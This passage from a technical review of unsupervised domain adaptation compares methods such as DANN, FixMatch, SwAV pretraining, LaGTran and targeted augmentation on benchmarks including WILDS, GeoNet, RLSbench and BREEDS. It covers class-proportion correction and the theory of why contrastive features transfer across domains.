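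Only part of this improvement comes from the new loss. On Camelyon17, ICON started from a network pretrained with SwAV, and ICON itself accounts for 2.4 points of the 11.8-point lead over ERM. On FMoW and iWildCam, it included Noisy Student's self-training. On all three datasets, it also used two additional techniques to sharpen the clusters. Yue and colleagues re-ran some baselines and got slightly different results. In their run, ERM reached 51.0 on GlobalWheat, which cuts ICON's lead there to 1.3 points. They also report that the other recent adaptation methods they tried on the benchmark either scored below ERM or could not handle the data.

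Scores from other papers suggest that the ranking of methods on iWildCam is unstable. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a third-party list of published results, includes a 2022 re-run in which FixMatch reached 35.2 and ERM 33.3. In 2021, ERM had scored higher than FixMatch. Okapi, a method introduced the same year as the re-run, reached 36.1. On the same list, ERM with a large vision transformer scored 41.4, so changing the backbone raised the score more than any of these adaptation methods did. FLYP, a fine-tuning method, reached 46.0 with a similar network. This is above the fully labeled ceiling of 44.0, but that ceiling applies only to ResNet-50.

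On Camelyon17, better augmentation worked about as well as using unlabeled data. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists 92.1% for ERM with augmentation targeted at this dataset, slightly more than SwAV's 91.4%. The backbone was again DenseNet-121.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers each use only a few of the datasets, and several of these papers train without unlabeled target data. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) presents a domain generalization method that trains the model to represent images of the same class similarly across source domains. With a pretrained ResNet-50, it raised average accuracy on Camelyon17 from 88.7% with ERM to 96.7%, but macro F1 on iWildCam only from 31.3 to 32.7. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns from data how images vary between domains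 and trains the classifier to ignore that variation. It gained about one point on FMoW. Large improvements on the Camelyon17 tumor images, where much of the shift is in color, have again not carried over to the other image datasets.

*Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses a handful of target images per domain to adjust a large pretrained image-text model. With a medium-sized network, it beat an earlier method of the same kind by 5.1 points of macro F1 on iWildCam and by 3.1 points on FMoW. With a larger network, the gains fell to 2.1 and 0.3 points. The paper's results table still lists ERM at 70.3% on Camelyon17, the 2020 score without strong augmentation.

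*Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) reports that the shift between hospitals is still a problem for newer backbones. Its experiment fine-tunes DINOv2, a large self-supervised image network, on the three source hospitals and uses pseudo-labels for the fifth hospital to decide when to stop training. The loss on held-out source data kept falling until the eighth pass through the data, but by then the model had overfitted to features specific to the source hospitals, so a developer who relied on source data alone would have stopped too late.

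Some of the new scores are hard to compare because the setups differ. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trains the original DenseNet-121 baseline on Camelyon17, but combines the fourth and fifth hospitals into one target and selects the model on source data. Other new adaptation methods aren't tested on these datasets. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) write in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that existing methods often struggle when target data is scarce or the source contains spurious correlations. The benchmarks they name are digits and three image collections with known spurious features, such as birds photographed against misleading backgrounds.

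## Do the methods work across countries, subpopulations and changed class proportions?

The negative transfer that Kalluri and colleagues found on GeoNet in 2023 extended beyond naming places in Asian photographs. None of the eight adaptation methods they tested beat the source-only model in any of four transfers between American and Asian images. The dataset has about 660,000 images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Models name either the type of place, from 205 classes such as kitchen or castle, or an object, from 600 classes such as candle or broom. Every model started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

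| Accuracy (%) | Scenes, USA to Asia | Scenes, Asia to USA | Objects, USA to Asia | Objects, Asia to USA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 36.3 | 21.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 |
| DANN | 29.6 | 16.6 | 32.9 | 38.4 |
| CDAN | 30.5 | 17.0 | 35.9 | 39.9 |
| MCC | 30.1 | 17.2 | 35.7 | 39.9 |
| Best of the eight | 34.7 | 17.8 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Fully labeled ceiling | 49.6 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 56.4 |
| Relative gain of the best | −12% | −9% | −1% | −1% |

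The methods also lost in all four transfers under a looser measure, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the model's five most likely. The same methods had clearly positive relative gains on DomainNet, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the losses.

### Backgrounds, objects and class proportions

Kalluri and colleagues argue that geography changes more than style. They treat an image as a foreground and a background that are independent of each other within a class, which gives

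p(x, y) = p × p(foreground | y) × p(y)

Each factor can differ between regions. Living rooms have different floors and walls (context shift), candles and castles have different shapes (design shift), and monasteries are more common in the Asian photographs and baseball stadiums in the American ones (label shift).

To measure the effect of label shift, they built a smaller version with 200 to 300 images per class, which kept about three quarters of the classes. For scenes, the drop in accuracy from American to Asian test images shrank from 20.1 to 12.9 points, mainly because accuracy on Asian images rose from 36.3% to 42.6%. For objects, the drop shrank from 19.4 to 15.4 points, mainly because accuracy on American images fell, while accuracy on Asian images barely changed (37.0% to 37.3%). Label shift therefore seems to explain part of the loss on scenes and perhaps little of the loss on objects,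 although removing the rarest classes also changed the task. The adaptation results in the table all come from the unbalanced data, where the lower bound on error for aligned features applies.

The evidence for context and design shift is less direct. Accuracy fell least for food, which looks much the same in both regions, and more for animals, whose surroundings differ, and for equipment, whose design differs. Adaptation did little to reduce these losses. The scene classes lost about as much accuracy between regions with CDAN as without it.

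### Two weaknesses in the GeoNet comparison

Kalluri and colleagues used the settings from each method's original paper, which were chosen for other benchmarks. A developer without target labels might well do the same, but these methods are sensitive to their settings, so tuning could improve the results.

The other weakness is that, for Asian scenes, the adaptation methods trained on a different kind of sample from the one used to test them. Only about 27,000 of the available human-labeled images came from Asia, and Kalluri and colleagues kept all of them for testing. For training, they searched Flickr for photographs taken in Asia whose tags matched exactly one class name, in English or one of six other languages, and used the matching tag as the label. Errors in these labels may also have lowered the Asian ceiling and the Asia-to-USA baseline.

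The object images from both regions went through the same selection process. On these images, the best method came within 0.3 points of the source-only model but did not beat it. The mismatch may explain why the losses were larger on scenes, but it can't explain why no method improved on objects.

The methods failed less often with a stronger backbone. *Tell, Don't Show!* (Kalluri, Majumder and Chandraker, 2024) compared six methods on GeoNet using ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer. Five of the six beat the source-only model in both object transfers, by 0.6 to 5.7 points. On scenes, five beat it from Asia to the USA, but five did worse than it from the USA to Asia, the transfer whose unlabeled images came from the tag search. Only PMTrans, which mixes patches of source and target images, gained in all four transfers, and it raised average accuracy from 46.5% to 50.2%.

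In a third GeoNet task, the two regions share 62 classes and each has 138 of its own, so the model must also detect images from classes found only in the target region. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the shared classes and accuracy on the target-only classes. A source-only model that rejects low-confidence images scored 50.2. Three adaptation methods designed for this problem scored 33.9, 47.3 and 51.8.

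### RLSbench: changing the class proportions alone

GeoNet changes class proportions and appearance together. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) varied the proportions separately. They started with 56 source-target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including Office-Home, VisDA, DomainNet, Camelyon17 and FMoW. For each pair, they left the source unchanged and tested the target at its original class proportions and at four levels of random change, with two runs of each. They trained more than 30,000 models on the resulting 560 pairs (56 × 5 × 2).

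A parameter α sets how much the class proportions change, with smaller values giving larger changes. For a target with two classes that are equally common before the change, each class's share has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points at α = 10 and 41 points at α = 0.5. At α = 0.5, one class often makes up nearly the whole target.

Garg and colleagues used no target labels for tuning. They gave all methods on a dataset the same backbone, took method-specific settings from the original papers, and stopped training when accuracy on held-out source data peaked. Stopping at the best target accuracy instead would have raised scores by about 2 points on image data and 8 on tabular data.

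With the original proportions or mild changes, adaptation often beat the source-only model. With larger changes (α = 0.5), every method except Noisy Student tended to fall below it on the image datasets. These methods included FixMatch, so the problem is not limited to feature alignment. Methods designed for changed proportions did not solve it. On images, versions of DANN and CDAN that reweight the source classes averaged within 0.2 points of the ordinary versions.

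### A two-step correction

The first step of Garg and colleagues' correction balances the classes during training. It samples the source data so that all classes are equally common. Before each pass through the data, it also predicts labels for the target examples and samples those examples so that the predicted classes are equally common. The adaptation method then runs as usual on the two balanced sets.

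The second step adjusts the trained classifier to the target's real proportions. If fⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and p̂ⱼ is the estimated share of that class in the target, the new probability is

p̂ⱼfⱼ / Σₖ p̂ₖfₖ

The estimate comes from the classifier's errors on source data. Suppose a detector flags 90% of tumor patches and 20% of normal patches in held-out source data as tumor, and flags 27% of all target patches. If the tumor share in the target is s, then 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.27, so s = 10%. A target patch with a predicted tumor probability of 70% then gets a new probability of 0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 21%, and its prediction changes from tumor to normal.

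This calculation assumes that the detector's error rates for each class are the same in both domains. If the new hospital's staining led the detector to flag 40% of normal patches instead of 20%, it would flag 45% of all target patches, and the calculation would give a tumor share of 36% instead of the true 10%.

Garg and colleagues report that the correction often adds 2 to 10 points of accuracy when class proportions change greatly, and changes accuracy by less than 0.5 points when they do not. With the correction, adaptation beat the source-only model even at the most severe level of change. The average effect over all levels is much smaller. The table shows averages for the 11 image datasets. The source-only model was corrected with only the second step, because balancing the source classes made no difference to it.

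| Average accuracy on images (%) | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| DANN | 70.9 | 71.8 |
| CDAN | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| FixMatch | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| Noisy Student | 69.7 | 69.6 |

Much of the lead over the source-only model comes from a few datasets. On VisDA, corrected CDAN reached 75.3%, compared with 52.1% for the reweighted source-only model. On FMoW, no adaptation method matched the reweighted source-only model's 70.3%, and the first step lowered CDAN from 60.8% to 57.0%. With 62 land-use classes and many wrong pseudo-labels, balancing the predicted classes may leave the real ones unbalanced.

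Reweighting lowered the source-only model's accuracy on three of the 11 image datasets: VisDA, Office-Home and DomainNet. These are the benchmarks with large changes of style, where error rates measured on the source are least likely to hold on the target.

On Camelyon17 in RLSbench, even uncorrected DANN averaged 86.7%, compared with 77.0% for the source-only model. In WILDS, DANN had done much worse than ERM. One likely reason is that the unlabeled and test patches have matching class proportions in RLSbench but not in WILDS. RLSbench also splits the target patches at random, so the unlabeled and test patches come from the same slides, which makes the task easier than adapting to one set of slides and predicting on another.

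On text and tables, most of the gain came from reweighting. It raised the source-only model from 86.8% to 89.1% on CivilComments and from 77.4% to 80.0% on predicting income from census data. The best adaptation method added another 0.2 points on CivilComments and 0.8 on income prediction. Reweighting also uses unlabeled target data, to estimate the class proportions, but it doesn't require retraining.

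### Rare subclasses and spurious features

The proportions of subclasses within a class can also change. In their 2020 study of distribution matching, Li and colleagues merged similar DomainNet classes into broader ones. They then resampled the target, but not the source, so that a few subclasses dominated each broad class. In a separate test, they kept the original classes and made some much rarer in the target. The table shows average accuracy over six pairs of styles, such as clip art to photographs.

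| Accuracy (%) | Changed class proportions | Changed subclass proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 45.4 | 56.0 |
| CORAL | 41.3 | 53.4 |
| DANN | 43.9 | 55.1 |
| CDAN+E | 47.2 | 53.6 |
| Self-ensembling | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| InstaPBM | 53.2 | 63.3 |

All eight feature-matching methods did worse than the source-only model when the subclass proportions changed. CDAN+E helped when class proportions changed but not when subclass proportions did, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' motorcycle example.

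The two methods at the bottom of the table do not match features. Self-ensembling trains a model to agree with a running average of its own earlier versions. InstaPBM, the method Li and colleagues propose, combines several objectives, of which the most useful was to maximize

H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

where H is entropy. This rewards confident predictions on individual images and variety across images. With two classes, if one image gets probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and another gets (0.1, 0.9), the value is 0.69 − 0.33 ≈ 0.37. If both get (0.9, 0.1), it is 0. Li and colleagues reward variety only up to a threshold, so the model doesn't have to predict all classes equally often. This objective alone reached 61.1% with changed subclass proportions.

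These results show that unlabeled data can help when the mix of subclasses changes. They don't show that it helps the rare subclasses, because the scores are averages and the common subclasses could account for the whole gain. Li and colleagues give no results for the merged classes without the resampling, so readers can't separate the effect of the subclass mix from that of the change of style.

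In RLSbench's BREEDS datasets, the target has entirely different subclasses from the source, and corrected FixMatch led the reweighted source-only model by only 0.3 to 2.0 points. On CivilComments in WILDS, where researchers did measure the worst-off group, the best adaptation method gained almost nothing. Evidence on spurious features is also mixed. In colored-digit experiments by Chen and colleagues, self-training helped only when the source model did not rely too heavily on color.

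### Text attached to the target images

Much larger gains on GeoNet came from another kind of unlabeled data, the captions and tags that web photographs often have. Kalluri and colleagues found in 2024 that text changes less than images do between regions. A text classifier trained on American captions lost 9.5 points of accuracy on Asian ones, while an image classifier lost 17.1 points between the same regions.

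LaGTran trains a small language model to predict the class of a source image from its accompanying text. The language model then assigns pseudo-labels to the target images based on their text. Finally, LaGTran trains an image classifier on equal numbers of labeled source images and pseudo-labeled target images. When the classifier is used, it needs only the image.

*TRUST* (Litrico, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2025) adds two components to this approach. Some captions describe their images badly, so TRUST uses CLIP, a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, to measure how well each caption fits. When the fit is poor, TRUST gives less weight to the caption's pseudo-label and more to the image classifier's own prediction. It also draws the features of two images together or pushes them apart depending on how similar their captions are.

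| Accuracy with ViT-B (%) | Scenes, USA to Asia | Scenes, Asia to USA | Objects, USA to Asia | Objects, Asia to USA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 44.9 | 36.9 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 46.5 |
| PMTrans (images only) | 46.2 | 40.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 50.2 |
| TextMatch | 53.1 | 50.1 | 49.7 | 54.8 | 51.9 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on source | 48.9 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 55.4 |
| LaGTran | 56.1 | 57.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 60.2 |
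| TRUST | 59.9 | 60.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 63.2 |

The captions and tags are not fully independent of the labels. LaGTran's text includes Flickr tags, and GeoNet's labels for the Asian scene training images came from such tags. The text for those images can therefore contain the label, which makes the setting closer to training with noisy labels. TextMatch, a control that labels each target image with the class name most similar to its text, beat the source-only model by 8.2 points on Asian scenes.

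LaGTran's gain can't come entirely from tags that reveal the label. It beat TextMatch by an average of 8.3 points, so the labeled source captions also helped. Kalluri and colleagues also tested a shift between first-person and third-person cooking videos, using written descriptions of the actions. TextMatch did no better there than the source-only model, at 12.0%, but LaGTran reached 21.6%, which closed about 70% of the gap between the source-only model and the 25.6% ceiling.

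When images have no text, a captioning model can generate captions. On DomainNet, LaGTran with generated captions averaged 72.4%, while PMTrans averaged 69.6% and the source-only model 60.4%. LaGTran's lead over PMTrans was 2.8 points, compared with 10 on GeoNet. The captioning model also adds knowledge from its own pretraining, so the unlabeled target images don't account for all of the gain.

TRUST has the same complication because it relies on CLIP. Litrico and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on labeled source images alone, and it averaged 55.4% on GeoNet, 5.2 points more than PMTrans achieved with unlabeled target images. TRUST scored 7.8 points higher than the fine-tuned CLIP, but it used target captions as well as target images.

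## Does self-supervised pretraining on source and target images beat classical adaptation?

Shen and colleagues tested a simple form of self-supervised pretraining for adaptation in 2022:

1. Combine the unlabeled images from source and target, and train a backbone on them with a contrastive loss.
2. Add a new classifier and train the whole network on the labeled source images.

A contrastive loss rewards the backbone for giving similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to copies of different images. Its general form is

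loss = average of d₊(φ(x), φ(x⁺)) − average of d₋(φ(x), φ(x′))

Here φ(x) stands for the features of x, and d₊ and d₋ measure the distance between features. The copies x and x⁺ come from the same image and form a positive pair, while x′ comes from a random image. For their theory, Shen and colleagues use a version called the spectral contrastive loss:

loss = −2 × average of φ(x)·φ(x⁺) + average of (φ(x)·φ(x′))²

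The second term discourages the backbone from giving every image the same features. If the backbone did this, both products would equal some number c, and the loss −2c + c² could not fall below −1. A backbone with a product of 0.9 for positive pairs and 0.2 for random pairs does better, with a loss of −1.8 + 0.04 = −1.76.

Most of the experiments used SwAV, which compares images through clusters instead of in random pairs. SwAV cuts several crops of different sizes from each image, then flips and blurs them and distorts their colors. It assigns one crop to clusters by comparing its features with a learned reference vector for each cluster, and trains the backbone to predict this assignment from another crop of the same image. It also spreads the images evenly over the clusters, so the backbone can't solve the task by putting them all in one cluster.

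### A comparison with the same data and augmentation

Two of the four benchmarks, Living-17 and Entity-30, belong to BREEDS, a set of subpopulation-shift tests made from ImageNet. Their source and target images share broad classes but come from different subclasses, so the source might have some species of bear and the target others. The third benchmark, DomainNet, uses 40 classes and all 12 transfers between four image styles. In the fourth, models are trained on STL-10 and tested on CIFAR-10, both collections of small photographs.

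No method started from ImageNet weights. Shen and colleagues ran each competing method with its standard augmentations and again with the strong augmentations used in pretraining. Besides DANN, they tested SENTRY, a self-training method that raises the model's confidence on target images whose predictions stay the same under augmentation and lowers it on the others.

| Target accuracy (%) | DomainNet | Living-17 | Entity-30 | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 |
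|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard augmentation | 26.7 | 60.2 | 52.7 | 44.8 |
| ERM, strong augmentation | 37.7 | 63.3 | 52.5 | 57.4 |
| DANN, standard augmentation | 38.4 | 65.6 | 57.5 | 46.8 |
| DANN, strong augmentation | 45.8 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| SENTRY, standard augmentation | 31.6 | 75.5 | 56.1 | 53.8 |
| SENTRY, strong augmentation | 25.8 | 74.5 | 58.9 | 43.7 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 44.9 | 75.1 | 62.0 | 75.4 |

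Pretraining clearly beat ERM on all four benchmarks, but it did not always beat the best adaptation method. It was 0.9 points behind DANN on DomainNet and 0.4 behind SENTRY on Living-17, and led by 3.1 points on Entity-30. Pretraining was also more consistent across benchmarks than the adaptation methods. SENTRY, for example, trailed it by 13 points on DomainNet.

Stronger augmentation explains part of pretraining's advantage over older methods. On DomainNet, pretraining leads ERM by 18.2 points if ERM uses standard augmentation, but by only 7.2 if both use strong augmentation. Switching DANN to strong augmentation moves it from 6.5 points behind pretraining to 0.9 ahead. On Entity-30, strong augmentation makes almost no difference to ERM or DANN, so it can't explain pretraining's lead there.

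The 18-point lead over the other methods on CIFAR-10 is less impressive than it looks, because an earlier adaptation method, Dirt-T, had already reached 75.3% in its own paper. For this test, Shen and colleagues also used a public backbone that its developers had pretrained on CIFAR images with SimCLR, another contrastive method, so the result doesn't show how well pretraining on images pooled from both domains works.

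Adding unlabeled images from other related domains raised accuracy to 51.7% on DomainNet, 82.0% on Living-17 and 65.9% on Entity-30. The other methods did not have these images, so comparing them with these results is unfair. But a developer who serves many domains can pretrain one backbone on all of them and reuse it, whereas DANN needs a new training run for each source-target pair.

### Why a classifier trained on sketches can work on photographs

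Contrastive pretraining leaves source and target features easier to tell apart than DANN does. On DomainNet, a classifier distinguishing between two styles of the same class had an error rate of 7.5% with SwAV features and 13.6% with DANN features. With SwAV features, distinguishing between two classes in the same style was about as easy, with a 7.0% error rate.

Shen and colleagues explain with a small example why such features can still transfer. There are four images: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Only the sketches have labels. Augmentation can blur the differences between them, because a crop may keep as little as 8% of an image, and removing the color makes a photo look more like a sketch. The connectivity of two images is the probability that augmentation produces them as a positive pair. It takes one of four values:

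- ρ for an image paired with itself.
- α for the same class in different domains, such as the clock sketch and the clock photo.
- β for different classes in the same domain, such as the clock sketch and the butterfly sketch.
- γ for different classes in different domains, such as the clock sketch and the butterfly photo.

Suppose these probabilities have relative sizes ρ = 6, α = 3, β = 2 and γ = 1. The features that minimize the spectral loss come from the eigenvectors of the table of connectivities. An eigenvector assigns a number to each image. Replacing each number with the sum of all four, weighted by connectivity, multiplies every number by the same constant, called the eigenvalue. For example, one eigenvector assigns 1 to both clocks and −1 to both butterflies. The weighted sum for the clock sketch is 6 − 2 + 3 − 1 = 6, so the eigenvalue is 6.

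There are four such patterns. The table lists their values in the order clock sketch, butterfly sketch, clock photo, butterfly photo. It also gives their eigenvalues for three sets of connectivities, all with ρ = 6.

| Pattern | Values | Eigenvalue | α = 3, β = 2, γ = 1 | α = 1, β = 3, γ = 2 | α = 3, β = 1, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (1, 1, 1, 1) | ρ + α + β + γ | 12 | 12 | 12 |
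| Domain | (1, 1, −1, −1) | ρ − α + β − γ | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Class | (1, −1, 1, −1) | ρ + α − β − γ | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Mixed | (1, −1, −1, 1) | ρ − α − β + γ | 2 | 4 | 4 |

If the backbone has room for three features, it learns the three patterns with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. With α = 3, β = 2 and γ = 1, it leaves out the mixed pattern. The constant feature is the same for every image, so only the domain and class features matter:

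- Clock sketch: (2, 2.4)
- Butterfly sketch: (2, −2.4)
- Clock photo: (−2, 2.4)
- Butterfly photo: (−2, −2.4)

The two sketches differ only in the second number, so a linear classifier that separates them with the widest possible margin uses only that number. It classifies both photos correctly, even though the first number still separates sketches from photos perfectly.

The method fails when α is below γ. With α = 1, β = 3 and γ = 2, the clock sketch is more strongly connected to the butterfly photo than to the clock photo, perhaps because the sketch and the butterfly photo have similar backgrounds. The class pattern now has the smallest eigenvalue, so the backbone instead learns the mixed pattern, which is positive for the clock sketch and the butterfly photo and negative for the other two images. A classifier trained on the sketches then gets both photos wrong.

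Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for many classes and many images, with random connections between the images. Given enough images, a classifier trained on source labels has low target error if ρ is larger than both α and β, and α and β are both larger than γ.

The condition on β may be stricter than necessary. With α = 3, β = 1 and γ = 2, the backbone leaves out the domain pattern and keeps the class and mixed patterns. The widest-margin classifier then uses both features, and its score is 6 + 4 = 10 for the clock sketch and 6 − 4 = 2 for the clock photo. The photo is closer to the boundary but still on the correct side. In this example, the classifier gets the photos right whenever α is above γ. *Beyond Separability* (2022) proves a more general result that also requires only that α be above γ.

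### Does connectivity predict accuracy on real images?

Shen and colleagues estimated the connectivity of two groups of images, such as clock sketches and clock photos, by training a classifier to tell augmented images of the groups apart and measuring its error rate. On Living-17, the averages were 36.6% for α, 21.4% for β and 19.6% for γ. On DomainNet, they were 27.4%, 32.9% and 25.1%. Both benchmarks meet the condition, though on DomainNet α is only about 2 points above γ. A developer could not run this check in practice because it requires class labels for the target images.

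The estimates also predicted where pretraining would work best. A formula using only the ratios α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in SwAV's accuracy across the 12 DomainNet transfers, after an adjustment for the difficulty of each target. The same formula explained an average of only 21% for the other methods. The ratio α/γ had much more influence than β/γ, with fitted exponents of 14.9 and 2.7 respectively. However, Shen and colleagues fitted the exponents to these same 12 transfers, which are a small sample.

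An experiment on Living-17 gives more direct evidence. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an image's domain, then pretrained only on the images whose domain it predicted with the highest confidence. This removed the images that best connect the two domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

SwAV's features also roughly resemble those in the clock example. Shen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on them and compared the classifiers' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. Class and domain classifiers had a similarity below 0.02, so their directions were almost unrelated. Source and target classifiers for the same class had a similarity of 0.40 on Living-17 but only 0.19 on DomainNet.

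### Tumors and wildlife

Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, examined contrastive pretraining on two WILDS datasets and found very different results. Accuracy on the Camelyon17 tumor images rose from 65.2% with ERM to 91.4%, while macro F1 on iWildCam's wildlife photographs rose only from 30.4 to 31.2. They estimated the connectivities in the same way as Shen and colleagues:

| Dataset | α | β | γ |
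|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 |
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 |

Camelyon17 meets Shen and colleagues' condition, but iWildCam does not, because its β is below its γ. Qu and Xie see this as consistent with the weak result on iWildCam.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The difference between β and γ on iWildCam is only 0.005, and it comes from 15 randomly selected pairs of groups. The dataset also meets the weaker condition of *Beyond Separability*, because α is well above γ. The ratio α/γ, which mattered most on DomainNet, is higher for iWildCam (1.53) than for Camelyon17 (1.05).

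The two backbones also had different pretraining data. For Camelyon17, SwAV used the dataset's own unlabeled slides, but for iWildCam it used ImageNet, so the gain of 0.8 points doesn't measure the value of unlabeled wildlife photographs. In WILDS 2.0, SwAV did train on such photographs and scored 3.2 points below ERM, which is better evidence that contrastive pretraining doesn't help on iWildCam.

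The gain on Camelyon17 looks larger than in WILDS 2.0 because Qu and Xie trained their ERM baseline without augmentation. The 91.4% score is 26.2 points above that baseline but only 9.4 points above the strongly augmented ERM model in WILDS 2.0.

### Targeted augmentation

Pretraining relies on generic alterations such as crops and color changes, which may not imitate the actual difference between source and target. Connect Later keeps the generic alterations for pretraining, but adds a targeted augmentation when the model trains on the labeled source data. The developer designs it to imitate the known shift:

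- For iWildCam, a program cuts the animal out of a photograph and pastes it onto a background from another camera that has recorded the same species.
- For Camelyon17, a program separates the colors of the tissue stains and varies them at random, to imitate the staining of different hospitals.
- For simulated telescope data, a program changes each object's redshift, which makes it look as if it were at a different distance.

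In the telescope task, AstroClassification, the model identifies 14 types of object, such as supernovae, from changes in their brightness. The source has labels for 6,274 objects, mostly bright and nearby, while the target objects are often faint and distant. When the program moves an object from redshift 0.2 to 0.8, it stretches the object's times and wavelengths by a factor of 1.8/1.2 = 1.5, so a flash that lasted 20 days now lasts 30. It also dims the object and adds noise like the telescope's. Unlabeled target data helps in designing these changes, because it shows roughly what range of redshifts to imitate. Pretraining for this task hides 60% of each object's measurements and trains the model to fill them in, instead of using a contrastive loss.

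| Target score | iWildCam (macro F1) | Camelyon17 (accuracy, %) | AstroClassification (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.4 | 65.2 | 61.3 |
| Pretraining | 31.2 | 91.4 | 67.8 |
| ERM with targeted augmentation | 36.1 | 90.5 | 67.5 |
| Pretraining and targeted augmentation | 36.9 | 94.9 | 79.9 |

Targeted augmentation without pretraining nearly matched pretraining on Camelyon17 and AstroClassification, and did much better on iWildCam. The Camelyon17 result suggests that knowing what differs between hospitals can help almost as much as pretraining on 600,000 unlabeled patches.

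Whether pretraining adds anything further depends on the dataset. It added 4.4 points on Camelyon17 and 12.4 on AstroClassification, but only 0.8 on iWildCam, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Self-training did not help on AstroClassification. Qu and Xie used the ERM model with targeted augmentation to label the target data, and the new model scored 65.2%, 2.4 points lower than the model that supplied the labels.

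Qu and Xie also constructed an example, with two source points and six target points, to show why the combination can work when neither part works alone. The generic alterations connect the target points well to each other, but connect each source point to target points of the wrong class, so pretraining alone gets every target point wrong. Targeted augmentation links the source to two target points of the right class but doesn't reach the other four, so ERM may get those wrong. With both, the correct labels pass from the source to two target points and from there to the rest, so the error is zero.

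### Adding self-training after pretraining

Contrastive pretraining and self-training can use the same unlabeled images one after the other. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks with SwAV on source and target images, trained them on the source labels, and then trained them with FixMatch on the target images. They started from random weights, used strong augmentation for ERM, and chose settings by accuracy on held-out source data, so tuning required no target labels. The first four datasets in the table belong to BREEDS.

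| Target accuracy (%) | ERM | FixMatch | SwAV | SwAV, then FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 60.3 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 82.2 |
| Nonliving-26 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 62.2 |
| Entity-13 | 68.3 | 77.9 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Entity-30 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| FMoW | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VisDA | 20.9 | 38.0 | 63.5 | 70.1 |
| Office-Home | 9.5 | 10.5 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 79.9 |
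| Mean | 48.9 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 67.6 |

The combination beat both of its parts on every dataset. Garg and colleagues report a gain of 3 to 8% over the better of the two. The table shows gains of 3.5 to 8.1 points on seven datasets and 1.8 points on the transfer from CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, another collection of small photographs. The results also support Shen and colleagues' earlier finding that SwAV does much better than ERM on Living-17 and Entity-30.

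On the satellite images in FMoW, FixMatch alone barely improved on ERM, but it added 3.5 points when used after SwAV pretraining. These scores are averages over two target periods, so they don't show that every region gained.

The Office-Home scores are low because the networks started from random weights. Source-only models that start from ImageNet weights average over 60% on that benchmark, more than twice the combination's score here. Garg and colleagues avoided ImageNet weights to isolate the effect of contrastive pretraining, but most developers would use them.

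The full gain required pretraining on target images. When Garg and colleagues pretrained on source images alone and then used FixMatch, average accuracy was about the same as with SwAV alone, roughly 5 points below the full combination. Adding FixMatch to SwAV also helped less without a shift between domains. When the labeled and unlabeled images came from the same distribution and only 10% of the labels were available, it raised average accuracy by 0.8 points, from 79.3% to 80.1%.

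To find out what each method contributes, Garg and colleagues froze the trained backbones and fitted new linear classifiers on top. Classifiers fitted with target labels were about 14 points more accurate on backbones with contrastive pretraining than on those without it, so pretraining produced features that separate the target classes better. Self-training had little effect on the accuracy of these classifiers, but it made classifiers fitted with source labels more accurate on the target. With SwAV pretraining alone, classifiers fitted with source labels were still clearly less accurate on the target than those fitted with target labels, so transfer is worse in practice than in the clock example.

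This division of labor can arise in a simple model. Suppose each input has one genuine feature, equal to 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, and 20 spurious features. In the source, each spurious feature is 1 or −1 according to the class. In the target, each is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. ERM weights each feature in proportion to its size in the source. In the target, the genuine feature therefore moves the score by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 toward the correct class, while the spurious features add noise with a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5, so accuracy is only about 52%.

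Self-training from this starting point fails because the spurious features determine most of the pseudo-labels. Contrastive pretraining strengthens the genuine feature relative to the spurious ones. The alterations randomly shrink each feature, which adds a lot of variation to the spurious features in the target and makes them less useful for matching two copies of an input. Pretraining doesn't remove the spurious features completely, so a classifier trained on source labels still uses them, but its pseudo-labels are accurate enough for self-training to remove most of that dependence. In simulations, contrastive pretraining followed by self-training reached near-perfect target accuracy, while ERM and self-training alone stayed near 50%.

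### Results from 2025 and 2026

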